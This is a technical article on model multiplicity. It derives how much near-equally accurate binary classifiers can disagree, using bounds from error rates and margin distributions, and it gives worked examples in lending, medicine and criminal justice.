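# How Much Near-Optimal Classifiers Can Disagree: Upper Bounds from Predicted Probabilities

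## Near-equal accuracy, predicted probabilities and the Rashomon set

Model multiplicity occurs when several predictive models perform about equally well on a task but differ in other respects, such as their predictions for particular people. For example, two credit models can each be right about 80% of applicants and still approve different ones. Statisticians had noted this by the 1980s, but it has drawn much more research since 2020, largely because lenders, courts and hospitals use such models in decisions about individuals. If one model may be only slightly less accurate than another, there is a mathematical limit on how many cases the two can disagree on. This limit depends on how close the probabilities for individual cases are to 50%, and so on the distribution of predicted probabilities.

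### Classifiers, accuracy and probability

A binary classifier is a rule that uses the features of a case (the recorded facts about it) to assign it one of two labels, 1 or 0. For a lender, the features might be income and credit history, with label 1 for an applicant who repays and 0 for one who defaults. Accuracy is the share of cases the classifier gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. A model that misjudges 200 of 1,000 applicants has an accuracy of 80% and an error rate of 20%. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers cannot know a model's accuracy on every possible applicant and must estimate it from the cases they have.

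Many classifiers first compute a predicted probability, which estimates the chance that the label is 1, and then compare it with a threshold, usually 0.5. With that threshold, a credit model predicts repayment for an applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.55 and default for one at 0.45. Applicants at 0.55 and 0.95 get the same label, although the prediction for the first is much less certain.

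The true conditional probability, written η (eta), is the chance that the label is 1 given all the features of a case. If 70% of applicants with exactly the same recorded income, debts and history would repay, η is 0.7 for each of them. η depends on which features the lender records. If the lender also recorded bank statements, these applicants would split into groups with different values of η.

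The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the more likely label, which is 1 where η is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20% of patients with the same test results have a disease. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "no disease" for all of them and is wrong for 20% of them. No classifier using the same features is more accurate on average, because the features don't distinguish the patients in this group who have the disease from those who don't.

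Departing from the Bayes-optimal answer has a price, which Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, work out case by case. The likelier label is right with probability max(η, 1 − η) and the other label with probability min(η, 1 − η). Reversing the prediction therefore loses, in expectation, the gap between them:

$$M = |2\eta - 1|.$$

This is the margin of the case. It is 0.4 for an applicant with η = 0.7, 0.1 for one with η = 0.55, and zero for one with η = 0.5. A lender who reverses the predictions for 100 applicants with a margin of 0.1 should expect about 10 fewer correct predictions.

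Nobody observes η directly, so developers often check a weaker property, calibration. Predicted probabilities are calibrated if a share v of the cases assigned probability v have label 1. If a cancer model scores 1,000 patients at 0.6 and 600 of them have cancer, the model is calibrated at that score.

### Baselines, rivals and two counts of disagreement

To say how far near-equal models can differ, one needs a model to measure from and a rule for what counts as near. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, supply both. Their baseline classifier, h₀, is the one a developer would ordinarily deploy: out of a stated class of models $\mathcal{H}$, it makes the fewest errors on n labelled examples. The tolerance ε is the largest loss of accuracy, as a share of all cases, that still counts as near-optimal. With $\hat{R}(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier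 h on the examples, the near-optimal classifiers are

$$S_\varepsilon(h_0) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon\}.$$

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose accuracy is no more than a set tolerance below the baseline's. Every member other than the baseline is a rival. If the baseline is 80% accurate and the tolerance is one percentage point, any model in the class with an accuracy of 79% or more is in the set.

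Marx and colleagues call the Rashomon set the ε-level set. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject in *Systemizing Multiplicity* and list "set of good models" and "set of competing models" as other names. Authors also compare models against different baselines. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the model with the lowest loss on the training data. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses any reference model that performs satisfactorily, and counts errors on test data. Dai and colleagues use the Bayes-optimal classifier. At the same tolerance, a mediocre baseline admits more models, some of them more accurate than the baseline itself.

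A flip is a case on which a rival gives the opposite answer to the baseline, and the disagreement rate of two classifiers is the share of cases on which their answers differ. Marx and colleagues summarise the whole Rashomon set with two numbers. Discrepancy is the largest disagreement rate between the baseline and any single rival:

$$\delta_\varepsilon(h_0) = \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon(h_0)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

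Here $x_i$ stands for the features of case i, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival differs from the baseline:

$$\alpha_\varepsilon(h_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon(h_0)} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)].$$

The formulas for discrepancy and ambiguity differ only in where the maximum is taken. Discrepancy requires one rival model to produce all the flips, while ambiguity allows a different rival for each case. A lender thinking of replacing its model would want the discrepancy, which is the largest share of decisions that switching to a near-equal model could change. Ambiguity is the share of applicants whose decision at least one near-equal model would reverse.

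Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, because every case flipped by the most discrepant rival also counts towards ambiguity, and other rivals can add more. Marx and colleagues give a toy example in which the gap is large. It has 100 cases with two yes/no features, 25 for each combination, and the correct label is 1 when exactly one feature is present. The classifiers are linear, meaning that they can only add up weighted features and compare the sum with a cut-off. No linear classifier gets all four combinations right, but four of them get three right, each erring on a different combination.

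| Features present | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four classifiers make 25 errors, so they all belong to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero. Take A as the baseline. B differs from A on 50 cases, those with only the first feature and those with both. C and D also differ from A on 50 cases each, so the discrepancy is 50%. But on every one of the 100 cases, at least one of B, C and D differs from A, so the ambiguity is 100%. The gap can also be wide in real data. In one set of US criminal-justice records, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% at a tolerance of 1%.

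### From conflicting explanations to conflicting predictions

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) used "Rashomon Effect" for the existence of many different models in a class with about the same minimum error rate. His simplest example was a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best. He printed three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. In his experiments with decision trees, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he found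 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

In a 1989 textbook that Breiman quoted, McCullagh and Nelder had already warned that data often point "with almost equal emphasis on several possible models" (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*). Breiman was concerned with explanation. If three equations fit equally well but differ in which variables are important, an analyst who has fitted only one has little basis for saying how the world produced the data.

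Models can work differently and still make the same predictions. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that agree on every data point, one using gender and the other using income and tax payments. They call such differences in a model's workings procedural multiplicity. In 2020 Marx and colleagues studied predictive multiplicity, in which models with near-equal accuracy give different predictions for the same case. They focused on predictions because many models are now built only to predict, and because in lending or criminal justice the prediction is what affects the person. The disagreement rate measures only predictive multiplicity.

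### Three sources of multiplicity

The simplest source of disagreement is a positive tolerance. A classifier that is allowed to lose some accuracy can flip some of the Bayes-optimal classifier's predictions, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the model class. If 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have η = 0.55, flipping the predictions for all 100 lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 10, which reduces accuracy by one percentage point. At zero tolerance, a classifier can flip only the predictions for cases where η = 0.5.

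How many predictions can flip within a given tolerance depends on how noisy the outcomes are. Rudin contrasts image recognition, where a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, with problems in which identical features can lead to different outcomes. Without noise, η is always 0 or 1, every margin is 1, and a tolerance of 1% allows flips on only 1% of cases. Rudin attributes the multiplicity that comes with noise to developers' choices. Noise makes complex models generalise badly, so developers retreat to simpler classes, where a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well. Noise also shrinks the margins, which leads to multiplicity more directly and without any assumption about what developers do.

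Restricting the model class can create multiplicity even when the features determine the label completely, as they do in the toy example. The Bayes-optimal classifier there makes no errors, so at zero tolerance any competing classifier must agree with it on all 100 cases. The four-way tie appears only because the class is limited to linear rules, none of which can represent the right answer. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, observes that a restriction that excludes the true model tends to leave many similar approximations competing, while one that keeps the true model and removes poor alternatives can shrink the Rashomon set.

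Finite data are the remaining source. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a developer can easily mistake a slightly worse model for a slightly better one. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical-image classifiers, reports that accuracies within a set of competing models differed by up to 16% on a breast-ultrasound task, yet formal tests found a statistically significant difference for only two models, both on an abdominal CT task. Marx and colleagues justify a positive tolerance partly on the grounds that a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use.

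More data would shrink this last source of multiplicity, and Parikh expects it to vanish in the limit. But if a developer keeps ε fixed at 1%, some multiplicity remains however large the sample grows, because classifiers can still flip predictions as long as the total loss of accuracy is at most 1%.

### The question in exact form

To find out how much disagreement the tolerance alone allows, one has to remove the other two sources. Let the baseline h₀ be Bayes-optimal, let the rival be any classifier at all, and count accuracy and disagreement over the whole population instead of a sample. The maximum disagreement is then

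$$D(\varepsilon) = \max_{h}\,\{\Pr(h \ne h_0) : \text{accuracy}(h) \ge \text{accuracy}(h_0) - \varepsilon\}.$$

D(ε) is the discrepancy of Marx and colleagues without the restrictions to a model class and a sample. Error rates alone bound it, because wherever two binary classifiers differ, one of them is wrong. The distribution of predicted probabilities gives a tighter bound. Changing the optimal prediction for a case raises the expected error on that case by its margin, so how large D(ε) can be depends only on ε and the cumulative distribution of margins, F, where F(t) is the share of cases whose margin is at most t.

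The baseline must be the Bayes-optimal classifier. In the toy example, D(0) is zero, but two linear classifiers with equal accuracy disagree on half the cases because both are far less accurate than the best classifier the features permit.

The answer also depends on what the predicted probabilities represent. F uses margins computed from η, but a developer has only a model's scores, which can differ from η even when the model is calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows this with a cancer model. Of the patients the model scores at 0.6, 60% have cancer, so it is calibrated there, but these patients may include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Suppose there are 1,000 such patients, half in each subgroup. If 0.6 were the true conditional probability for each of them, every margin would be 0.2, and a tolerance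 of 1% would allow 50 flipped predictions. But if the features reveal the subgroups, another classifier can flip the predictions for all 500 patients in the low-risk subgroup and raise accuracy from 60% to 90%.

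## The bound that follows from error rates alone

The baseline's error rate, R, and the tolerance, ε, are enough to bound how much two classifiers can disagree, even when the predicted probabilities are unknown. The baseline can be any classifier, Bayes-optimal or not, and the cases can be a sample or a whole population, as long as both classifiers are applied to the same ones.

### Counting right and wrong answers

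Sort the cases by which classifier gets them right, and let a letter stand for the share in each group:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | a | c |
| **Baseline wrong** | b | d |

With only two labels, the classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is b + c. The baseline's error rate is R = b + d and the rival's is c + d, so the rival's extra error is c − b.

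A rival in the Rashomon set can lose at most ε of accuracy, so c − b ≤ ε. It also cannot correct more errors than the baseline makes, so b ≤ R. Together these give

$$b + c = 2b + (c - b) \le 2R + \varepsilon.$$

Marx and colleagues proved this bound on discrepancy in 2020. If a lender's model is wrong about 20% of applicants and the tolerance is 1%, a rival model can differ from it on at most 41% of them. The error rate R is doubled because each error the rival corrects allows it to make a new one elsewhere without raising its error rate, and the models disagree in both cases.

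Marx and colleagues reach the same result geometrically. They treat the true labels, the baseline's predictions and the rival's predictions as three points, and the distance between two points depends on the number of cases on which they differ. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two sets of predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the labels. Disagreement is therefore at most the sum of the two error rates, and the rival's error rate is at most R + ε.

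This argument ignores errors that the two classifiers share. In the table, the two error rates add up to b + c + 2d, so disagreement equals their sum minus twice the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. A rival's disagreement with the baseline reaches 2R + ε only if the rival's error rate is R + ε, the maximum allowed, and the two share no errors.

With three or more labels, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, so b + c no longer counts every disagreement. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the sum of the error rates is still an upper limit. Disagreement cannot exceed b + c + d, the share of cases that at least one classifier gets wrong, and the sum of the error rates, b + c + 2d, is at least that large.

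### Pairs at the two limits

The difference between two classifiers' accuracies is a lower limit on how often they disagree, because b + c is at least |b − c|. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both the lower and upper limits with an old model that is 90% accurate and a new one that is 91% accurate. At the lower limit, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of cases, so the two disagree on 1%. At the upper limit, each is right wherever the other is wrong, and they disagree on 19%. A developer could confirm that the new model is better by labelling 10 disagreements in the first case, but would need almost 1,000 labels in the second, where the new model is right on only 10 of every 19 disagreements.

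For two equally accurate classifiers the lower limit is zero, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues show how a developer can reach it. They trained an image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories. When the runs had different starting weights and saw the training pictures in different orders, average accuracy was 91.7%, and two runs disagreed on 8.0% of the test pictures. The upper limit at that accuracy is nearly 17%. When they fixed both the starting weights and the order, and trained on an ordinary processor, disagreement fell to zero with accuracy almost unchanged.

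The four linear classifiers in the toy example of Marx and colleagues reach the upper limit on disagreement. Classifiers A and B are both right on 50 cases, only A is right on 25, and only B is right on the other 25, so they are never wrong on the same case. They disagree on 50% of cases, which is exactly 2R because the error rate R is 25% and the tolerance is zero. The same holds for every other pair of the four.

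Marx and colleagues recommend measuring discrepancy from the best baseline available, because a less accurate one leaves more "room" for multiplicity.

### Disagreement between trained models

The disagreement between trained models usually falls well inside these limits. On the criminal-justice records where Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17%, the baseline had an error rate of 32.7%, so the bound at a tolerance of 1% is 66.4%. The linear rival they report with the most disagreement had an error rate of 33.6% and differed from the baseline on 16.8% of the training cases. These figures give b ≈ 8% and c ≈ 9% in the table, so even a rival chosen to disagree as much as possible corrected only about a quarter of the baseline's errors.

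Ordinary retraining gives similar results. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small neural networks to classify molecules and materials. For each of nine datasets, they trained ten networks on different random resamples of the training data and compared all 45 pairs. The table shows their results for three of the datasets alongside the limits that follow from the networks' accuracies.

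| What the model predicts | Average error rate | Lower limit | Observed disagreement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a molecule enters the brain (BBB-Martins) | 13.3% | 1.7% | 8.0% | 26.6% |
| Whether a molecule blocks an enzyme (BACE) | 22.1% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 44.2% |
| Whether a porous material withstands heat (MOF-thermal) | 28.2% | 1.5% | 21.8% | 56.4% |

The lower limit on disagreement is the average difference in accuracy between two networks, and the upper limit is twice the average error rate. Observed disagreement was between 26% and 39% of the upper limit on all nine datasets.

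Part of the reason is that independently trained models sometimes make errors on the same cases by chance. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) calculates how often independent runs should disagree. Suppose a learning algorithm gets a given case wrong in a fraction e of its training runs. Two independent runs disagree on that case when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Averaged over all cases, expected disagreement is at most the same formula evaluated at the average error rate. For the enzyme dataset this gives about 34%, compared with the worst case of 44%. The observed figure of 16% is lower still because some molecules are hard for nearly every network, and the networks tend to make the same mistake on them.

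*Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022) reports that two training runs of a deep network disagree on a share of cases very close to their error rate, or about half the upper limit. Bounds for models that forecast numbers can be even looser. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) derives limits on how far the forecasts of two models in the Rashomon set can diverge. The forecasts of trained models diverged by only a small fraction of these limits, even at the starting points where they diverged most. Divergences at those points still averaged roughly 17 to 21 times the error scale of a naive forecast.

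### The same bound for model updates

Predictive churn is the share of predictions that change when a developer replaces a deployed model with an updated one. A bank that retrains its credit model each year might keep the same accuracy and still reverse its decisions on many applicants. With the old model as baseline and the new one as rival, churn is b + c. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, therefore obtain the same two results. Churn is at most the sum of the two error rates, and at most 2R + ε if the new model's error rate is within ε of the old model's.

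The result holds however the developer updated the model, whether with new data, new features or a different algorithm. But it requires both error rates to come from the same labelled cases, and the tolerance to refer to error rates. The second condition is easy to overlook because researchers often define the Rashomon set by a training loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct label. Two models can be within 0.01 of each other on that loss but differ by more than one percentage point in accuracy.

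If the update improves accuracy, the limit is slightly lower. When the error rate falls from R to R − g, the update can change at most 2R − g of the predictions. For the models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, R is 10% and g is 1%, so the limit is again 19%.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also give a bound that would be much tighter for stable training methods. It builds on a result of Cormier and colleagues for two models trained on independent samples of n cases. They call a training method β-stable if replacing one training case changes the model's score for any case by at most β. They also use a smoothed form of churn, in which a correct answer counts as partly wrong if its score is within γ of the decision threshold. If the update removes no features and the order of the training cases has no effect, expected smoothed churn is at most

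$$\frac{\beta\sqrt{\pi n}}{\gamma}.$$

For methods such as support vector machines, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Watson-Daniels and colleagues then let a developer swap each of the two models for any member of its Rashomon set. Each swap adds ε to the limit, so the two swaps together add 2ε.

The added 2ε does not limit churn as Cormier and colleagues defined it. They average the absolute difference between the two models' losses, so a corrected error and a new error each count as one change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues omit the absolute value, which lets corrected errors and new errors cancel. In the table's terms, the 2ε limits the net change, c − b, but not the total, b + c. Classifiers A and B have a net change of zero, yet they disagree on half the cases. If rivals replace two baselines with error rates R₁ and R₂, the error rates alone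 guarantee only that the rivals' predictions differ on at most R₁ + R₂ + 2ε of the cases.

### Errors that no rival can correct

The derivation of 2R + ε allows b to be as large as R, in which case the rival corrects every error the baseline makes. This happens in the toy example, where B is right on all 25 cases that A gets wrong. A rival cannot do this when the errors come from uncertainty that the features cannot resolve.

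A rival must make the same prediction for all applicants with identical records. Suppose 70 of 100 such applicants will repay and the baseline predicts repayment for all of them, making 30 errors. A rival can correct those errors only by predicting default for all 100, which adds 70 new errors. Marx and colleagues use the same fact to speed up their search for the best linear classifier. For each pair of training cases with identical features and opposite labels, they add the constraint that the classifier gets exactly one wrong.

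A small sample can hide the problem. If no two applicants in it have the same record, a sufficiently flexible rival can memorise their labels and correct all the baseline's errors on them. On new applicants with an η of 0.7, about 70% of the rival's default predictions would again be wrong.

The bound can be much larger than the actual maximum disagreement. For example, if 1,000 applicants with different records each have an η of 0.7, the Bayes-optimal baseline predicts repayment for everyone and has an expected error rate of 30%. At a tolerance of 2%, the bound is therefore 62%, or 620 applicants. But each flip reduces the number of correct predictions by 0.4 on average, and the tolerance allows a reduction of only 20, so a rival can flip at most 50 predictions, or 5%.

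A population with more varied probabilities has the same problem. Consider 1,000 people in five groups, from near coin tosses to near certainties, for whom the Bayes-optimal classifier has an error rate of 18.4%. At a tolerance of 2%, the bound is

$$2 \times 18.4\% + 2\% = 38.8\%.$$

To disagree on 388 people, a rival would have to correct all 184 of the baseline's expected errors and make 204 new ones. But the baseline already makes the best possible use of the features, so a rival can correct any of those errors only by flipping predictions that are at least as likely to be right as wrong.

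## The randomised classifier that disagrees most

If the baseline is Bayes-optimal, flipping one of its predictions lowers expected accuracy by the margin of that case. A classifier therefore disagrees with the baseline as often as the tolerance permits if it flips the cases with the smallest margins. It may have to choose at random whether to flip each case that ties at the cut-off, because flipping all of them could exceed the tolerance.

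### The cost of a set of flips

A randomised classifier may decide a case by a weighted coin toss instead of a fixed rule. A lender's model might approve applicants with a certain record 30% of the time. Let φ(x) (phi) be the probability that a rival flips a case with features x. If the rival is deterministic, φ(x) is always 0 or 1.

The chances of the two labels add up to 1 and differ by the margin M. The baseline's answer is therefore right with probability (1 + M)/2, and the opposite answer with probability (1 − M)/2. The coin toss can depend only on the features, because the classifier has no access to the label. So the rival is right with probability

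$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{1+M}{2}+\varphi\,\frac{1-M}{2}=\frac{1+M}{2}-M\varphi.$$

The term Mφ is the accuracy lost on that case. Averaging over the population, with E for the average, gives the two quantities that matter:

$$\text{accuracy}(h_0)-\text{accuracy}(h)=\mathbb{E}[M\varphi],\qquad \Pr(h\ne h_0)=\mathbb{E}[\varphi].$$

If the baseline were not Bayes-optimal, some flips would raise accuracy and the first formula would fail.

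Dai and colleagues introduced the finite form of this identity to study Rashomon sets. They describe a classifier's answers to N people by a flip vector θ, a list with a 1 for each person whose Bayes-optimal prediction the classifier reverses and a 0 for everyone else. With $p_i$ for the true conditional probability of person i and $w_i = |2p_i - 1|$ for the margin,

$$\text{acc}(\theta)=\text{acc}(\theta_0)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i w_i,$$

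where $\theta_0$ is the vector of zeros that stands for the Bayes-optimal classifier. There are 2ᴺ flip vectors, one for every possible way of answering N people. Those that cost at most ε make up what Dai and colleagues call the "largest possible Rashomon set".

They compute accuracy from the probabilities, not the observed labels. Otherwise a classifier could beat the Bayes-optimal one by happening to predict repayment for an applicant who was unlikely to repay but did. They also warn, in the preprint of their paper, that supervised learning may not be able to find some members of the set, because developers usually fix a model class and fit it to separate training data. A limit on disagreement within this set therefore holds for trained models too, but their disagreement may not reach it.

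### Cheapest flips first

Finding the maximum disagreement now means choosing the flip probabilities:

$$D(\varepsilon)=\max_{0\le\varphi\le1}\ \mathbb{E}[\varphi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[M\varphi]\le\varepsilon.$$

Every flipped prediction adds the same amount to disagreement, but some flips increase expected error more than others. Disagreement within the allowed error is therefore greatest when the flips are those that increase error least.

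This example uses the 1,000 people in five groups for whom the error rates alone gave a bound of 38.8%. In the table, each group's name is the probability of its more likely label. On average, the baseline classifies 52 + 60 + 140 + 270 + 294 = 816 people correctly, an accuracy of 81.6%. A tolerance of 2% allows up to 20 extra expected errors.

| Group | People | Margin | Cost of flipping everyone | Best flip probability | Expected flips | Cost |
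|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 60% | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 16 |
| 70% | 200 | 0.40 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 300 | 0.80 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 98% | 300 | 0.96 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the whole 52% group adds only 4 expected errors, which leaves 16 of the allowed 20. Flipping the whole 60% group would add 20, so the rival flips each person in that group with probability 16/20 = 0.8. It then disagrees with the baseline on 180 people on average, or 18%. The same 20 errors would allow only 50 flips in the 70% group, 25 in the 90% group or about 21 in the 98% group.

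The result, D(2%) = 18%, is less than half of the bound from error rates, which allows for a rival that corrects all 184 of the baseline's expected errors. The rival that disagrees most corrects 80 of them, 48 in the 52% group and 32 in the 60% group, and makes 100 new ones.

### Why no other rule does better

In general, the best rule has a cut-off t and a coin weight γ (gamma):

$$\varphi^*(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M<t,\\ \gamma & \text{if } M=t,\\ 0 & \text{if } M>t.\end{cases}$$

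To find the cut-off, raise t from zero until flipping every case with a margin of at most t would cost at least ε. The coin weight then spends whatever the cases below the cut-off have left over:

$$\gamma=\frac{\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}[M;\,M<t]}{t\,\Pr(M=t)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[M;\,M<t]$ is the error added by flipping every case below the cut-off, as a share of the whole population. In the example, t is 0.2 and γ is (0.020 − 0.004)/(0.2 × 0.1) = 0.8. If no cases lie exactly at the cut-off, the formula divides by zero, but the value of γ then makes no difference. If ε is at least the average margin, the rival can flip every case and stay within the allowed added error.

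An exchange argument shows that this rule is optimal. Suppose another rule flips the prediction for a person in the 70% group but leaves people in the 52% group unflipped. Undoing that flip reduces the expected number of errors by 0.4, which leaves room to flip ten people in the 52% group. A similar exchange increases disagreement whenever a rule flips a case above the cut-off and leaves one below it unflipped.

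To cover every possible rival at once, let φ be the flip probabilities of any rival within the tolerance, and compare them with φ* case by case. Below the cut-off, φ* is 1, so φ* − φ cannot be negative, and t − M is positive. Above the cut-off, φ* is 0, so φ* − φ cannot be positive, and t − M is negative. At the cut-off, t − M is zero. In every case, then,

$$(\varphi^*-\varphi)(t-M)\ge 0.$$

Averaging over the population and rearranging gives

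$$t\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\varphi^*]-\mathbb{E}[\varphi]\big)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[M\varphi^*]-\mathbb{E}[M\varphi]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The last step holds because φ* uses the whole tolerance and no permitted rival uses more. Dividing by t, which is positive, shows that φ* disagrees with the baseline at least as often as φ does. When the tolerance is zero, t is also zero and we cannot divide by it. In that case, the rival that disagrees most flips every case with a margin of zero and no others.

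The proof also shows that any other rival that matches the maximum must agree with φ* on every case except those exactly at the cut-off, because both sides of the last inequality must then be zero. Which of the cut-off cases it flips can vary, as long as it flips the same share of them as φ*.

### Flipping everyone at the same rate

The simplest way to spend a tolerance is to ignore the margins and flip every prediction with the same probability q. This costs q times the average margin. Because the baseline's accuracy a is the average of (1 + M)/2, the average margin is 2a − 1, and the largest affordable rate is

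$$q=\frac{\varepsilon}{2a-1}.$$

For the five groups, uniform flipping produces a disagreement of 0.02/0.632, or about 3.2%. The optimal rule produces nearly six times as much for the same loss of accuracy. Uniform flipping produces less because about 19 of its 32 expected flips fall in the confident 90% and 98% groups, where they account for almost 17 of the 20 added errors.

Uniform flipping still gives a useful guarantee, because we can calculate it without knowing the margins. For any population with a Bayes-optimal accuracy of a, D(ε) is at least ε/(2a − 1), up to 100%. The two are equal when every case has the same margin, since every flip then lowers expected accuracy by the same amount. The 1,000 applicants who each had an η of 0.7 are an example, with a limit of 0.02/0.4 = 5%.

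An accuracy of 81.6% and a tolerance of 2% therefore place the maximum disagreement between 3.2% and 38.8%, and both ends are possible. The upper end occurs if 368 of the 1,000 people are exact coin tosses and the other 632 are certain. A rival can then flip the baseline's predictions for all 368 coin tosses without losing accuracy, and use its 20 extra errors to flip 20 of the certain cases. Only exact coin tosses, among the kinds of unavoidable uncertainty, let a rival correct all the baseline's errors without losing accuracy, because flipping them creates as many errors as it corrects.

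### The same solution in other problems

Choosing flips is a knapsack problem, in which items with different weights and values are packed into a container of fixed capacity to maximise their total value. When items can be cut, the best method is to take them in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, and cut the last one to fit, a solution George Dantzig published in 1957. No known method solves every large instance quickly if the items must stay whole. Here each person is an item with weight M and value 1, and the container holds Nε. Because all the values are equal, Dantzig's method takes people in order of margin, smallest first. The 0.8 in the 60% group corresponds to cutting an item.

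Every flip has the same value here, which makes this problem easier than the one Dai and colleagues mainly study. They look for flips that reduce a disparity between two demographic groups, such as a difference in approval rates, so their flips differ in value as well as in margin. If group A has the higher approval rate, turning one of its approvals into a rejection narrows the gap by 1/|A|, where |A| is the size of the group, and turning a rejection in group B into an approval narrows it by 1/|B|. Flipping the smallest margins in the whole population may therefore not be best, because a flip with a larger margin in a small group may narrow the gap more. Their method takes the gap-narrowing flips with the smallest margins in each group and searches for the best way to divide the flips between the groups. Most of the computing time goes into sorting people by margin.

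Statisticians faced a closely related problem in the 1930s. A hypothesis test classifies data as either "noise" or "signal". The Neyman–Pearson lemma describes the test that detects a real signal most often, given a limit on its rate of false alarms. This test uses the ratio of the data's probability under "signal" to its probability under "noise". In the version given in *Session 15* (Bell, 2004), the test classifies the data as signal when the ratio is above a threshold, as noise when it is below, and as signal with probability γ when it equals the threshold.

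The flipping problem becomes a hypothesis test if the "signal" distribution is the population and the "noise" distribution is the same population with each case weighted by its margin. Flipping a case corresponds to declaring a signal, so the detection rate is E[φ] and the false-alarm rate is E[Mφ] divided by the average margin. The ratio of signal probability to noise probability is highest where the margin is smallest. In the five-group example, a 2% tolerance becomes a false-alarm limit of about 3.2%, and the best test has a detection rate of 18%. Uniform flipping corresponds to a test that ignores the data and declares a signal equally often whether or not there is one, so its detection rate is also about 3.2%.

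A worked example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 20* uses the coin in the same way. A single yes/no observation is "yes" with probability 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other. Rejecting the 0.2 hypothesis after every "yes" would be wrong 20% of the time when that hypothesis is true. To keep that rate at 5%, the best test rejects it after a "yes" with probability 1/4. This probability is the allowance divided by the amount that rejecting after every "yes" would use, 0.05/0.20, just as the 0.8 is 16/20.

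*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post on the lemma, explains the threshold as a price. A test should cover more data until the next piece adds too little detection to justify the extra false alarms. For flips, allowing one more expected error at a cut-off of t permits 1/t more flips. Each expected error permits 25 flips in the 52% group, 5 in the 60% group and only 2.5 in the 70% group. The first few errors a developer tolerates can therefore permit far more disagreement than later ones.

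The closest published result about classifiers concerns abstention, in which a model passes difficult cases to someone else, such as a doctor. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, limit the share of cases on which a classifier may abstain and minimise its errors on the rest. The best classifier abstains where η is closest to 0.5, and the margin therefore smallest, and randomises at the cut-off if necessary. They credit Chow (1957) with the first version of the rule, for populations with no ties at the cut-off.

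Abstention minimises errors under a limit on the number of cases skipped, whereas the disagreement problem maximises the number of cases changed under a limit on errors. Both problems rank cases by margin, so they can select the same people. With an abstention limit of 18%, the best classifier for the five groups would abstain on the whole 52% group and 80% of the 60% group. This would avoid 80 expected errors, whereas a rival that flips those predictions would add 20.

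### When the rival needs a coin

*The Shadow Price of Power* calls the situations where randomised tests help "boring, merely-technical complications". Whether that is fair for flips depends on how many cases share a margin at the cut-off and whether their records differ.

If the margins are continuously distributed, ties are negligible and the rival classifier does not need to randomise. Shekhar and colleagues found the same for abstention. For example, if the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rival can flip every case with a margin below 0.2. These cases make up 20% of the population and have an average margin of 0.1, so flipping them raises the expected error rate by exactly 2 percentage points.

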